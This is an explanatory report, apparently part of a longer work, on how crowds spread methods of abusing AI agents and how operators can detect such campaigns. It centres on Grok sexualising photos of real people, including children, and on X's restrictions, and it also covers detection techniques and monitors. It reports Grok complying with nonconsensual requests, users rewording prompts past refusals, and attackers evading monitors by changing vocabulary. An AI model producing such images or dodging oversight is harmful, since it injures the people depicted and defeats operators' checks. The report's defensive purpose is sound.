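Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns the social network X. When a user mentions Grok's X account in a reply, Grok answers publicly in the same thread. In December 2025 and January 2026, large numbers of users had it turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images without their consent. Because both the requests and the results were public posts, outsiders could count them, and no other public case of mass abuse of an AI agent has such good figures.

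The public setting probably also made the abuse spread faster. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, point out that people used to need a separate tool to make such an image and then had to distribute it somewhere else. On X, a single reply did both. Each successful request also showed other readers how to make one and that the method worked, so nobody had to write it up. In the Bass model, that would mean a high imitation coefficient (q).

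According to Digital Camera World's *The internet is calling out Grok for “nudifying” photos*, an investigative report had described the behaviour in May 2025. That was about seven months before it became a mass trend. The Quint searched X for the start of the later wave, and the earliest recent successful request it found was from 17 December. Requests increased on 27 December, and by 30 December Grok had received hundreds.

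A marketing practice and a product change may have set off the rise. Copyleaks' *Grok and the Rise of Nonconsensual Image Manipulation* (2025) traces it to adult-content creators who asked Grok for sexualised images of themselves as marketing. Other users almost immediately made the same requests about women who had not consented. Fontana and colleagues date the launch of Grok's image editing to December, and Fortune (2026) reports that late that month Grok apparently began fulfilling many requests to alter other people's pictures.

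On 31 December Musk posted Grok-made images of this general kind to his followers, and interest "exploded", according to *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a *New York Times* analysis by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026). They report that Grok posted 311,762 images of all kinds in the nine days before, and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, a fourteenfold rise from about 35,000 a day to about 490,000.

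Musk's post doesn't explain the whole rise, because use was already growing quickly. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British campaign group, worked from a total of 4.6 million images for the eleven days from 29 December to 8 January. Subtracting the newspaper's 4.4 million leaves very roughly 200,000 for 29 and 30 December, or 100,000 a day. The week before would then have averaged only about 16,000 a day. Both totals are rounded and may rest on different data, so these daily figures could easily be off by half. But they fit the increase that The Quint saw from 27 December, and they suggest that use was already multiplying within days when Musk amplified it.

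### How many of the images were sexualised

Conger and colleagues ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images from 1 to 7 January. One model picked out images containing women, the other identified which of those were sexual, and people checked a selection. They concluded that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images, or 41%, were sexualised images of women.

The Center drew a random sample of 20,000 images, of which 12,995, or 65%, met its definition. Extrapolated to the full total, that is just over three million, or about 190 a minute, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The Center's figure should be higher than the newspaper's 1.8 million because it counted men and children as well as women. Musk sued the Center in 2023 over earlier research on X, and a court dismissed the case. Even if the Center were biased against Musk, that would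 not explain the newspaper's figure, which came from separate data.

In a third count, deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh found about 6,700 sexualised images an hour over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Star, *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X*. Five other leading websites for such images averaged 79 an hour. Indicator's *Grok’s mass undressing event isn’t an aberration. It’s the new normal* mistakenly gives 6,700 as the figure for the whole day, which understates the total by a factor of 24.

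Oh's figure is more likely to be too low than too high, because she probably captured only part of what Grok was posting. She calculated that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised, which implies a total output of about 7,900 images an hour, but the newspaper's total averages more than 20,000 an hour over the nine days.

None of these counts measures how many people were involved. One user could request a single image or several hundred, so the figures can't be used to estimate p and q for the Bass model.

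### Why the counts give no doubling time

On 31 December, Copyleaks put the rate at roughly one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute, or 60 an hour. Five or six days later, Oh found 6,700 an hour. If the two figures were comparable, they would imply a 110-fold rise, with the rate doubling about every 20 hours.

That doubling time would be meaningless. Copyleaks, which sells software for detecting AI-made images, based its figure on a brief look through the public photo tab of Grok's account. It counted only the images it saw there that seemed to show real women and gave no clear sign of consent. Oh analysed a full day of images by different criteria. The change of method could account for much or even most of the apparent growth.

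Copyleaks saw only a small part of the total. Grok posted about 1,400 images an hour on average in the nine days before Musk's post. The European nonprofit AI Forensics collected 20,000 of Grok's images from 25 December to 1 January and classed 53% of them as showing people in minimal clothing (*AI-generated Image Abuse*, 2026). At that share, Grok would have posted several hundred such images an hour even in those quieter nine days.

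A count by Reuters has the same problem. Its reporters found 102 attempts in ten minutes on what appears to have been 2 January, according to Dawn's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot is facing widespread backlash on X*. That rate, about 610 an hour, falls between the other two but isn't comparable with them, because Reuters counted requests, and only those it could identify in one short period at midday in New York. To measure a doubling time, someone would have to apply one definition to the same source at regular intervals. The nine-day totals come closest, because one company collected the posts for both periods, but two averages can't show how quickly the change happened.

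### What X's restrictions achieved

X first limited Grok's image-making on X to paying subscribers on 8 January, or 9 January in some accounts. Conger and colleagues report that this cut the number of images significantly. AI Forensics found that verified users, who generally pay, had made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. If verified users kept making images at the same rate, total output would have fallen by about 78%.

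On 14 January, X said it had taken technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing photographs of real people in this way, and that the rule also applied to paying users. The next day, free users could still edit pictures through a button on the image, as Matthews (2026) reported for the *Washington Times*. The restrictions did not cover Grok's separate website and app.

Even so, the share of Grok's images that AI Forensics flagged fell from about half around New Year to under 10% on 13 and 14 January, so most of the fall had happened by the time X announced the new measures. X may have added filters before announcing them, which is roughly how AI Forensics interprets the drop. People who still had access to the feature may also have wanted different things from those who had lost it.

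The restrictions didn't end the abuse. On 22 January, Conger and colleagues wrote that Grok now largely ignored the best-known request but still granted some close variants. A day later, The Quint found that paying subscribers were still making and sharing such images. Reddit users had discussed how to reword requests that Grok had begun to refuse.

Fontana and colleagues measured the abuse that remained. They collected a roughly random sample of public Grok conversations between 19 February and 27 March and examined 50,041 in which Grok had produced an image. An AI model flagged likely cases of abuse, and a human annotator confirmed 1,526, about 3% of the conversations examined. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture, so those may have been consensual.

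The comparison with January is loose because this count was much stricter, requiring both an explicit request and an image that complied with it. But the drop from about half to 3% is probably too large for the difference in definitions to explain. Of the 839 users responsible for the remaining cases, 170 had done it more than once and accounted for 56% of cases. The nine most active users accounted for 20%. Most people had evidently stopped, while a small group continued, much as a few people had kept refining jailbreak prompts in 2023.

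X's restrictions were probably the main cause of the decline, since the flagged share collapsed within about a week of the first one. It is hard to say how much they contributed, though, because there is no comparison group to show what would have happened without them. Indicator had predicted, just as the first restriction took effect, that the trend would probably fade by itself, and in the Bass model new users become scarce after the peak even if the operator does nothing.

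Indicator quotes an abuser in a Telegram group who had wanted the method kept to private groups from the start. He complained that using it so much under women's posts would ruin it for everyone. He was right that attention would bring restrictions, but by then thousands of people with no stake in keeping the method working were using it in the open.

### Whether this was a flaw at all

Grok may have given users only what xAI meant to allow. AI Forensics argues that the system worked as intended, since users needed no trick to get what they asked for. xAI had offered a mode for adult content since August 2025, and the press had described this misuse in May. Indicator also cites a CNN report that, shortly before the wave, Musk had complained in a meeting about the limits on Grok's image generation.

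Some evidence suggests that xAI did not intend Grok to make nonconsensual sexual images. X's rules already banned nonconsensual nudity, and Musk wrote in early January that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes a post from Grok's account that admitted "lapses in safeguards". That post is weak evidence, because a chatbot can produce an apology on request without knowing what its developer intended. xAI itself replied "Legacy Media Lies" when Reuters asked it about images of children.

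Most plausibly, xAI deliberately built a permissive image editor and left out a limit it had good reason to know it needed. Unlike in the Instagram takeovers, no software failed. Grok is therefore a poor example of how a hidden flaw becomes known, but it is still good evidence of how fast more people join in once abuse starts, because users copied one another as they would have copied an exploit.

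The operator's attitude affected how long the abuse lasted. Meta switched off its support assistant on the day it discovered the takeovers. X imposed its first limit about twelve days after the rise of 27 December. In that time its head of product, Nikita Bier, announced the highest engagement in the company's history. X gained traffic from the surge, whereas the voucher shop loses £10 each time someone exploits its agent.

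Regulators have not had to decide whether it was a bug. On 12 January, Ofcom (2026), the British communications regulator, began investigating whether X had done enough to assess and reduce the risk and to remove the images quickly. In October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and on complaints and reporting, according to Digital Policy Alert. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) similarly treats the European Commission's investigation as a test of whether the law on systemic risks should have prevented the episode. An EU ban on AI tools made for this purpose took effect at the start of December 2026.

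### Two bank glitches

Banks record every withdrawal against a named account, so when a crowd exploits a bank's mistake, the bank can work out who took what. In the two best-known cases, ordinary customers learned of a way to get money and shared the method, though no AI agent was involved.

Early on Saturday 16 March 2024, customers of the Commercial Bank of Ethiopia, the country's largest bank, discovered that they could withdraw or transfer more money than they had. Many were students. The bank said the news had spread across universities mainly through messaging apps and phone calls. It took the bank several hours to freeze transactions.

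Early press reports put the sum at more than $40 million. The bank's president, Abe Sano, later said the loss was about 801 million birr, or $14 million. The higher figure probably included transactions that customers had the money to cover. About 15,000 customers had taken money that wasn't theirs, an average of roughly $930 each. By late March the bank had recovered around three quarters of the money, but 567 customers had returned nothing.

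The abuse at the Ethiopian bank spread faster than in the worked example, with 15,000 people taking part within hours, compared with 10,700 after twelve hours in the example. The bank had tens of millions of customers, so a much smaller fraction of them took part, but the comparison shows that the invented values of p and q are not wildly high. It also shows that a method can spread very fast from person to person without a famous account promoting it, at least when the reward is cash and the method can be explained in a phone call.

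In the American case, the method spread more by broadcast. In the last days of August 2024, videos on TikTok and X promoted an "infinite money glitch" at Chase, the consumer bank of JPMorgan Chase. People deposited cheques they knew were worthless and withdrew part of the money before the cheques bounced. The videos presented this ordinary cheque fraud as a discovery. Chase closed the gap within days.

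Chase's losses are much less well documented than those in Ethiopia. In October 2024 the bank began suing customers who had taken the largest sums, including a Houston man who, it said, owed about $290,000 after a $335,000 cheque bounced. It was reportedly investigating thousands of possible cases, but it has published no total for its losses. The lawsuits can't be used to estimate one, since Chase presumably sued over the biggest debts first.

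In both cases people used accounts in their own names, at institutions that were bound to notice. Some may have believed that a bank's mistake entitled them to the money, and others may have felt safer because so many people were doing the same. Operators of AI agents therefore can't assume that identifying users through a login will deter abuse, although it should make the money much easier to recover.

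### The cases compared

The quiet phase is the hardest part of any case to measure, because people who benefit from a secret have no reason to record when they learned it. Meta's 44-day period is unusual because it has official start and end dates. The 23-day average lag for jailbreak prompts doesn't measure the quiet phase, because many of those prompts were already public when the lag began. Measures of scale are more common but inconsistent. Some operators count attempts, others count victims or money, and few can say how many people took part.

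| Case | Quiet phase | Public phase | Measure of scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram takeovers, 2026 | At least six weeks | A few days at most | 20,225 people affected; number of abusers unknown |
| Grok image editing, 2025–26 | Unclear: press report in May 2025, first request of the later wave found on 17 December | About 12 days from the rise on 27 December to the first limit; some abuse continued | 4.4 million images in nine days, at least 41% sexualised; number of users unknown |
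| Watsonville car dealer's chatbot, 2023 | Unknown | One weekend | About 3,000 attempts, by the vendor's count; number of people unknown |
| Chipotle's support bot, 2026 | Unknown | About three months from the disputed first post to the software, which then worked for only days | 824 stars on GitHub; users and computing taken unknown |
| Fortnite's Darth Vader, 2025 | None known | Began on the first day; end unknown | Unknown |
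| Commercial Bank of Ethiopia, 2024 | Unknown, but hours at most | Several hours | About 15,000 customers and 801 million birr |
| Chase cheque trend, 2024 | Unknown | A few days | Thousands of possible cases; total loss unknown |

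## How operators can spot a campaign in their own logs

Conversations with a customer-facing agent leave records, and an operator that checks them early in a campaign can act while each hour of delay still adds little damage.

### What a shared method leaves behind

People who copy the same method may be otherwise unconnected, living in different towns and paying with different cards. But they ask the agent for the same thing in the same few days, often in similar words. An operator can look for five signs of this, though each can also have an innocent cause.

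| Sign in the logs | How abuse causes it | Innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Similar wording from unrelated accounts | Readers paste a line from a forum | A button that suggests a question |
| A rise in one rare tool action | Vouchers go from forty a day to thousands | A courier strike makes many parcels late |
| New visitors arriving together | A forum link sends them | A sale or a newsletter |
| Unusually long or off-topic chats | People wear the agent down or give it their homework | A confused customer |
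| An outcome that should never occur | One order gets two vouchers | An employee fixes a mistake by hand |

Few flaws produce all five signs. Someone who takes a second voucher has a short, polite chat about a late parcel, so a search for strange conversations would miss that chat. People who use a support bot for free computing have off-topic chats but may never trigger a tool. An operator could have spotted the users of ChipotlAI Max by looking for conversations without a matching page visit.

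Operators need more than chat text to spot a campaign. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends also logging the details of each tool call, the policy decisions and the model version, and watching for unusual bills.

An agent that behaves correctly can appear to fail in a transcript. *CARE* (2026), which examines real customer service logs, describes a customer who wanted a refund for an order cancelled because the courier was late. The customer was frustrated, and the agent never gave the refund's status and displayed an order from a different merchant. Inspection found that the agent had behaved correctly, because the customer hadn't selected an order yet and the rules at that stage allowed the agent only to ask which one they meant.

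*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists what to log for fourteen kinds of threat. For example, it recommends searching messages for phrases that tell the model to ignore its rules, to catch prompt injection, and counting invisible characters, to catch disguised text. The list leaves out ordinary software vulnerabilities, so an operator that followed only this list could miss the double vouchers.

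### Alarms on outcomes

The most dependable alarm checks the results of the agent's actions rather than the conversation. The operator lists outcomes that should never occur, such as a reset link going to an address that isn't on the account, or two vouchers for one order. A small program compares every tool call with the list and alerts someone at the first match, so the operator doesn't have to choose a threshold. At Meta, such an alarm could have gone off on the first day of the breach.

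A separate alarm is useful even when a programmer could add the missing check to the function itself, because people forget checks and later updates break them. The alarm still works in both cases if it doesn't rely on the function it monitors. To tell whether an order has already had a voucher, it should read the shop's payment records, because using the voucher function for this would repeat its mistake.

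Operators can also spot a loss without working out what the customer intended. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), which tests fraud detection for AI agents that spend money, gives the example of a supplier with the correct web domain and payment address that delivers a real service but charges 30% more than its own listed price. A detector that looks for attacks would find nothing wrong, but comparing the payment with the price list reveals the loss immediately.

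Outcome rules only catch outcomes that somebody thought of beforehand, and many losses look plausible one at a time. In one *Argo-Bench* (2026) task, AI agents search a year of order records for couriers who split "never arrived" refunds with their regular customers. Honest couriers having a bad week and customers whose buildings have a parcel thief are both far more common than cheats. Wrongly dismissing an honest courier costs about $384, while each fraudulent partnership costs about $140 in refunds.

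GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash all scored 100 on this task, while at least ten other models scored 0. Some models can evidently do this kind of investigation, but an operator would have to test its chosen model on past cases before letting it close accounts.

### Counting events

A large number of events may be suspicious even when each one is legitimate. The simplest rule sets a limit on how many can occur in a fixed period. *An Autonomous AI Security Agent for Banking* (2026) describes one that flags more than 15 password reset requests from the same city within ten minutes. This would catch a script running from one place, but the Instagram thieves faked their locations, so their requests may have appeared to come from many cities.

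A fixed limit also misses a rise that stays just below it hour after hour. Statisticians catch such rises with a cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

S = max(0, S + x − k)

Here x is the number of events in the latest hour, S is a running total that starts at zero, and k is an allowance that the operator subtracts every hour. S never falls below zero, so quiet hours can't offset a later rise in events. The alarm goes off when S passes a level the operator chose.

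The allowance lies between the normal rate and the rate the operator wants to catch. Heidema, Stoepker and colleagues (2026), in *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts*, give the standard formula, which is the difference between the two rates divided by the natural logarithm of their ratio. If 10 events an hour is normal and 20 is the rate to catch, k is 10 / ln 2, or about 14.4. With the alarm level at 15, five hours might look like this:

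| Hour | Events (x) | x − 14.4 | Running total (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | −2.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 11 | −3.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 18 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 24 | 9.6 | 13.2 |
| 5 | 33 | 18.6 | 31.8 (alarm) |

A fixed alarm at 30 events an hour would also have gone off in the fifth hour. But if the count had settled at around 20, that alarm would rarely have gone off, while S would have grown by 5.6 an hour on average and passed 15 in three or four hours.

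A lower alarm level gives earlier warning but more false alarms. With a level of 5, the alarm in the example would have come in the fourth hour. But when the true rate is a steady 10, an hour with 20 or more events still happens by chance about once every twelve days, and each one would set off the alarm. With a level of 15, false alarms would be more than three years apart on average. The extra hour's delay in the example costs the voucher shop about 23 vouchers above the normal rate, or £230, which is too little to justify waking somebody for a false alarm every twelve days. If each event were a stolen account, the lower level might justify the extra false alarms.

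Some operators may prefer several alert levels. StatTools' *CUSUM and Shewhart Charts for Poisson Distributed Counts Explained* suggests yellow, orange and red alerts, set so that false ones come on average once every 20, 50 and 100 observations. With hourly counts, a false yellow alert would come about once a day and a false red one about every four days, so operators who count by the hour should set much longer intervals for all three.

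In practice, operators don't know the true normal rate and have to estimate it from past counts. In simulations by Heidema and colleagues, charts that relied on such estimates gave false alarms more often than planned in 40% to 60% of cases. Experts have recommended using at least 200 past observations, or just over eight days of hourly counts, but for an event that happens once in ten hours, even 1,000 observations left large errors. Heidema and colleagues calculate stricter alarm levels to allow for errors in the estimate. When they tested their method on chikungunya infections among travellers, it detected nine major outbreaks with one false alarm.

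Customers also don't arrive at a steady rate. The shop could estimate a normal rate for each hour of the week, but each estimate would gain only one new observation a week. Counting by the day avoids this problem but is too slow to catch a campaign that grows within hours.

The choice of counting rule matters little once a method is public. In the worked example of the double-voucher campaign, about 120 people took a second voucher in the first hour, at a shop that normally issues forty vouchers a day, and almost any rule would flag that. Counting is hardest in the quiet phase, when a few people take a few vouchers each.

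### Why most alerts are false when abuse is rare

Operators can also run a detector, usually a small model that reads each message or conversation and flags likely abuse. Suppose an agent has 100,000 conversations a day, of which 100 are abusive. The detector catches 90 of them and has a false positive rate of 1%, so it also flags 999 of the 99,900 legitimate conversations. Reviewers get 1,089 alerts, and only about one in twelve is actual abuse. At five minutes per alert, reviewers need about 91 hours to get through one day's alerts.

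The same detector's alerts are much more reliable at the height of a campaign, when the operator hardly needs them. If 10,000 of the 100,000 conversations are abusive, it flags 9,000 of them and 900 honest ones, so ten out of eleven alerts are right.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about attacks on computer networks. He imagined a small office whose computers produce a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alerts to be true. With a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alerts would be true. Axelsson thought that people who got mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore them all.

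Detectors for hijacked AI agents have the same problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports on one detector that gave 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of cases were attacks. If only 0.1% were attacks, about one alert in 250 would be true. The figures also depend on the honest cases in the test, because detectors flag some kinds of innocent behaviour more than others. An operator therefore can't learn much from a vendor's accuracy figure without knowing how rare the abuse was in the test and what the honest traffic looked like.

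Reducing false positives helps more than catching a few extra abusers. According to a calculation in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), when one item in a thousand breaks the rules, even a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all alerts false.

### Grouping similar messages

Reviewers can handle far more alerts if software first groups similar messages. Near-duplicate hashing does this with the least computing power. A program cuts each message into overlapping runs of a few words, turns each run into a number and keeps some of these numbers as a fingerprint. Two messages that share most of their fingerprint are probably copies with small changes, such as a different order number.

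Hashing fails when people reword the text, which they can do with any chatbot. *TeleTwin* (2026), a study of online influence campaigns, notes that language models make such surface signals easy to avoid. Embeddings are better at matching reworded messages. An embedding model turns each message into a long list of numbers, and messages with similar meanings get similar lists even if they share few words. The software compares each new message's list with the average list for each existing group, then adds the message to the closest group or starts a new one if none is close enough.

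The software then ranks the groups by how fast the number of different accounts in them is growing. An invented day at the voucher shop might produce these groups:

| Group | Accounts yesterday | Accounts today | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is my parcel? | 2,000 | 2,100 | 1.05 times |
| Change of delivery address | 400 | 390 | 0.98 times |
| Parcel stuck in a courier strike | 30 | 600 | 20 times |
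| Late parcel, in the forum's wording | 2 | 50 | 25 times |

The forum's message ranks first by growth, though it would rank last by size. The courier strike ranks second by growth, but a reviewer can dismiss it after reading a few messages. Very small groups often double by chance, so the operator should set a minimum size or run a cumulative sum (CUSUM) test on each group.

Grouping helps with the base-rate problem because copied messages fall into the same group, while most false alerts don't. In the earlier example, the 90 true alerts might form one or two large groups, and the 999 false ones might form several hundred small groups. A reviewer who reads five messages from each of the twenty fastest-growing groups reads 100 messages instead of 1,089. Some false alerts will also form large groups, but a reviewer can dismiss a whole group at once.

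Embeddings would probably group the forum's message with every other complaint about a late parcel, because it means the same thing. Hashing would keep it separate until people started to reword it. If people complain in their own words from the start, neither technique will help, and the shop has to rely on its rule about two vouchers for one order.

### Detectors go out of date

Abusers change their methods, so a detector trained on last year's prompts gradually misses more abuse. Julien Piet and colleagues measured this in *JailbreaksOverTime*, using 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month's prompts and left it unchanged, and the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

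Having people label new prompts every week would be expensive, so Piet and colleagues retrained the detector each week on its own labels. With the false positive rate held at 0.1%, this cut the share of jailbreaks it missed from about 4% to 0.3%, as good a result as retraining on correct labels. It worked because the prompts changed slowly. Each week's new jailbreaks were similar enough to the old ones for the detector to recognise them, and training on them prepared it for the next week's. Starting with one week of labelled prompts instead of a month made the results clearly worse.

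If a completely new kind of jailbreak appears, the detector may label it honest and then learn from its own mistake. The team therefore added active monitoring, which tests what a suspected method can do:

1. A filter picks out conversations in which the model gave a harmful answer.
2. A language model separates the user's message into the reusable method and the specific request.
3. The system combines the method with ten other harmful requests, each of a different kind, and sends them to a test model.
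4. If the answers contain at least five different kinds of harm, the system reports a jailbreak.

At a false positive rate of 1%, active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers. The retrained detector did better on these familiar prompts, but it caught only 10% and 14% of the successful prompts from two kinds of automated attack that were absent from the data. Active monitoring caught 51% and 79% of them.

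These results probably overstate how well both systems would work in practice. About one prompt in six was a jailbreak, far more than an operator would normally see. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks came from 76 templates, which the team sampled according to their popularity on the website JailbreakChat to imitate how people choose them. The data also contain only single messages, and the team assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector. The prompts are three years old, and people who abuse a company's agent today may change their methods faster.

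Active monitoring also works only for methods that unlock many different requests, and the double-voucher trick unlocks only vouchers. An operator could adapt the idea by replaying a suspicious conversation on a test copy of its agent, with a different account and order. If the test account also gets a second voucher, others can repeat the method.

### Systems that look across conversations

Anthropic built a system called Clio to study how people use Claude without having staff read their chats (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A model summarises each conversation, software groups the summaries by their embeddings, and a model gives each group a title. The groups form a hierarchy that analysts can browse. In a test with almost 20,000 artificial chats, Clio assigned 94% to the right category. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

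Clio found abuse that was invisible in single conversations. Many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was harmless, but further investigation showed that the accounts were working together, and Anthropic removed them. Other accounts used an identical, complex prompt to draw Claude into sexual role play. Some abusers used formats that would have evaded simple text matching.

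Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to find groups of conversations that Anthropic's existing detectors wrongly flagged, such as requests for help with CVs or with the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. Anthropic doesn't ban accounts based on Clio's groups alone. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio isn't useful for finding rare behaviour. It would probably miss the early phase of a campaign, when only three or four people are using a method.

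A second Anthropic system, described in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), uses a model to summarise each interaction and then summarise the summaries, usually for one user at a time. This can expose a user who has Claude click on advertisements all day, even if no single click is suspicious. Human raters judged 96% of the first-level summaries accurate enough to decide whether there was harm. The system is less useful than Clio for spotting a mass abuse campaign, because many participants have only one conversation. It would suit the few who keep coming back, such as the nine users behind a fifth of the remaining Grok cases.

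Both systems analyze past conversations. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes one that monitors conversations as they happen. It scores each message for suspicion and groups it with similar messages from other accounts. When several moderately suspicious messages accumulate in one group, a language model reads them together and decides whether to block the latest. About 99% of traffic passes with almost no added delay.

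One test used hacking tasks that an attacker had divided among many accounts. With ten honest conversations for each harmful one, a monitor that read multiple conversations together caught 81% to 87% of the attacks and wrongly blocked 2.4% to 3.1% of honest conversations. A monitor that read one conversation at a time caught 75% at a similar error rate. With a hundred honest conversations for each harmful one, the first monitor caught 66% and the second 55%, with about 1.5% of honest conversations blocked. For an agent with 100,000 conversations a day, that would mean blocking about 1,500 honest ones, so an operator would do better to send these alerts to a reviewer than to block people automatically.

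The attackers in this test tried to look unrelated. Most people who copy a method from a forum don't bother, so a crowd of them should be easier to catch. Six testers spent two months attacking the monitor, and it also caught ordinary jailbreaks, though this wasn't planned, because the testers kept reusing variants of the same prompt even when they changed accounts. They could delay detection by changing their vocabulary, which split their messages between groups.

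Once an operator has found a group of accounts, it needs to know whether it faces a crowd or one organiser, because banning accounts won't stop a crowd. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns in which three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, around 670 per account, to train their own models. Anthropic found many variants of the same prompts and, in DeepSeek's case, synchronised timing and shared payment methods. A crowd of strangers who had read the same post would have separate payment cards and irregular timing, and many would stop after one or two attempts.

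### Voice calls

An operator can apply the same techniques to a voice agent if the transcripts are reliable. In a chained pipeline, which converts speech to text before the model processes it, the stored transcript is exactly what the agent read. If the model takes in audio directly, a separate program may have to transcribe it for the log, and that transcript may differ from what the model understood.

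Speech recognition errors make it harder to group similar calls. Ten callers who repeat the same sentence may produce ten slightly different transcripts, especially over a bad line, and hashing may not match them. Embeddings work better when the errors are small, but not when a number or product name is wrong. Recognition errors also tend to be more common for some accents, so a detector may miss more abuse by those callers or wrongly flag more of them.

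Tool records avoid many transcription errors. If a customer orders 18,000 cups of water, the order contains that number however the customer pronounced it, and a rule on quantities can catch it. For calls without a tool action, the operator can still count unusually long calls or repeated calls from one number. Before acting on a suspicious group of calls, a reviewer should listen to a few of the recordings, since a strange transcript may just be a transcription error.

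### What privacy rules out

Customers give support agents their addresses and sometimes mention illnesses or debts, so an operator can't keep every conversation and let all its staff search them. Clio's ordinary reports leave out groups with too few accounts or conversations. This protects individuals, but it would also hide a method that only a few people know. For safety investigations, Anthropic turns this protection off, allows results to be traced to accounts, and restricts access to a few authorised staff. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) shows that private details can leak even from summaries like those in the ordinary reports.

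A company that deleted all its logs after 30 days could not have traced the start of a breach that lasted 44 days. It could delete conversations on schedule but keep a record of tool actions for longer, with the time, the type of action and a code in place of the customer's name. That record would be enough to count events and date the first abuse, but it would not show what anyone wrote.

### Operators who see only a dashboard

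A small shop that rents its agent from a vendor may have no access to raw logs, only to a dashboard showing the number of chats, the share the agent resolved and a satisfaction score. Those figures could improve during a campaign, because people who have just received a free voucher are unlikely to complain.

The shop can still monitor its own records of how many vouchers it has issued, which orders they belong to and what the vendor charges for each conversation. To apply an outcome rule, it can list any order with two vouchers in a spreadsheet and check the list every morning. If the shop issues only a few vouchers a week, it can read every one and doesn't need a CUSUM.

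The vendor is better placed than any one client to find a method that works on several of them. If forty clients each have three odd conversations, each client can easily overlook its three, but the vendor could see a group of 120. It can search for such groups only if its contracts let it compare clients' conversations. It can more easily watch traffic, as Fullpath did at Watsonville.

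## What forums, customers and researchers can reveal first

A forum reader, a customer or a reporter may learn of a method of abuse before the operator's logs trigger an alarm. Outside signals can also confirm an alarm, as when a jump in vouchers coincides with a post on a deals forum. These signals reach different people in the company at different stages of a campaign, and all of them can be misleading.

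| Signal | Who usually sees it first | When it tends to arrive | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report from a security researcher | Whoever reads the security inbox | Sometimes before any abuse | The behaviour may be harmless or hard to repeat |
| Complaints from victims | Support staff, or the agent itself | From the first days of abuse | They resemble everyday complaints |
| Resale offers | People who watch black markets | In the quiet phase | Sellers lie, and seldom reveal their method |
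| Posts naming the company's bot | Forum members, then marketing staff | Early in the public phase | Faked screenshots, jokes, old methods reposted |
| Videos | Social media users | Early in the public phase | Editing, or many failed attempts left out |
| Journalists' questions | The press office | Hours or days before a story | The reporter may have believed a hoax |

Customers can give early warning only if the abuse harms them. They don't complain about the double-voucher trick, because only the shop loses money. Someone who lost an Instagram account in April 2026 did have good reason to contact Meta, but no warning to the company from before 31 May is known. One complaint is weak evidence of abuse because people often lock themselves out of accounts, and an agent that handles complaints may close them one by one without any human noticing the increase.

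An operator can learn from a resale offer that somebody has a supply of something, but not how they got it. Voucher codes are an exception if the shop records which conversation produced each one, because it can then look up a code it finds on sale and read how the seller got it.

Finding methods in forum posts takes a lot of filtering. The system that Gasmi and colleagues built checked its sources every hour and cut about 2.1 million posts a day to 43,000 worth a closer look. They altered each collected prompt in 71 ways for testing, and 2.0% of the test runs succeeded, so the share of posted methods that work could be quite different. A shop has an easier job because it can search for its own name alongside words such as "chatbot" or "voucher".

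Journalists can sometimes see activity that the operator can't. Pixel Envy's *The Telegram Group Jailbreaking Grok* links to a 404 Media report on a chat group. It also quotes reporters who examined about 1,200 links to images and videos from Grok's app and website. Output there is not public by default, but outsiders could see these results because users had shared the links.

In the Grok case, Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) also published an outside count, Genevieve Oh's hourly figure, on 7 January, a day or two before X first restricted the feature. X could have made the same count from its own records, so the article probably added more pressure than information.

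### Checking a claimed method

Suppose a stranger emails the voucher shop a screenshot of its agent issuing a second voucher. Anyone can edit a web page's text in their browser before taking a screenshot, so the picture alone proves little. The shop can search its logs for the agent's exact reply. If the logs are complete and go back far enough, a genuine screenshot will match a conversation in them. Chipotle could have used such a search to support its claim that someone had faked the picture of its bot writing code.

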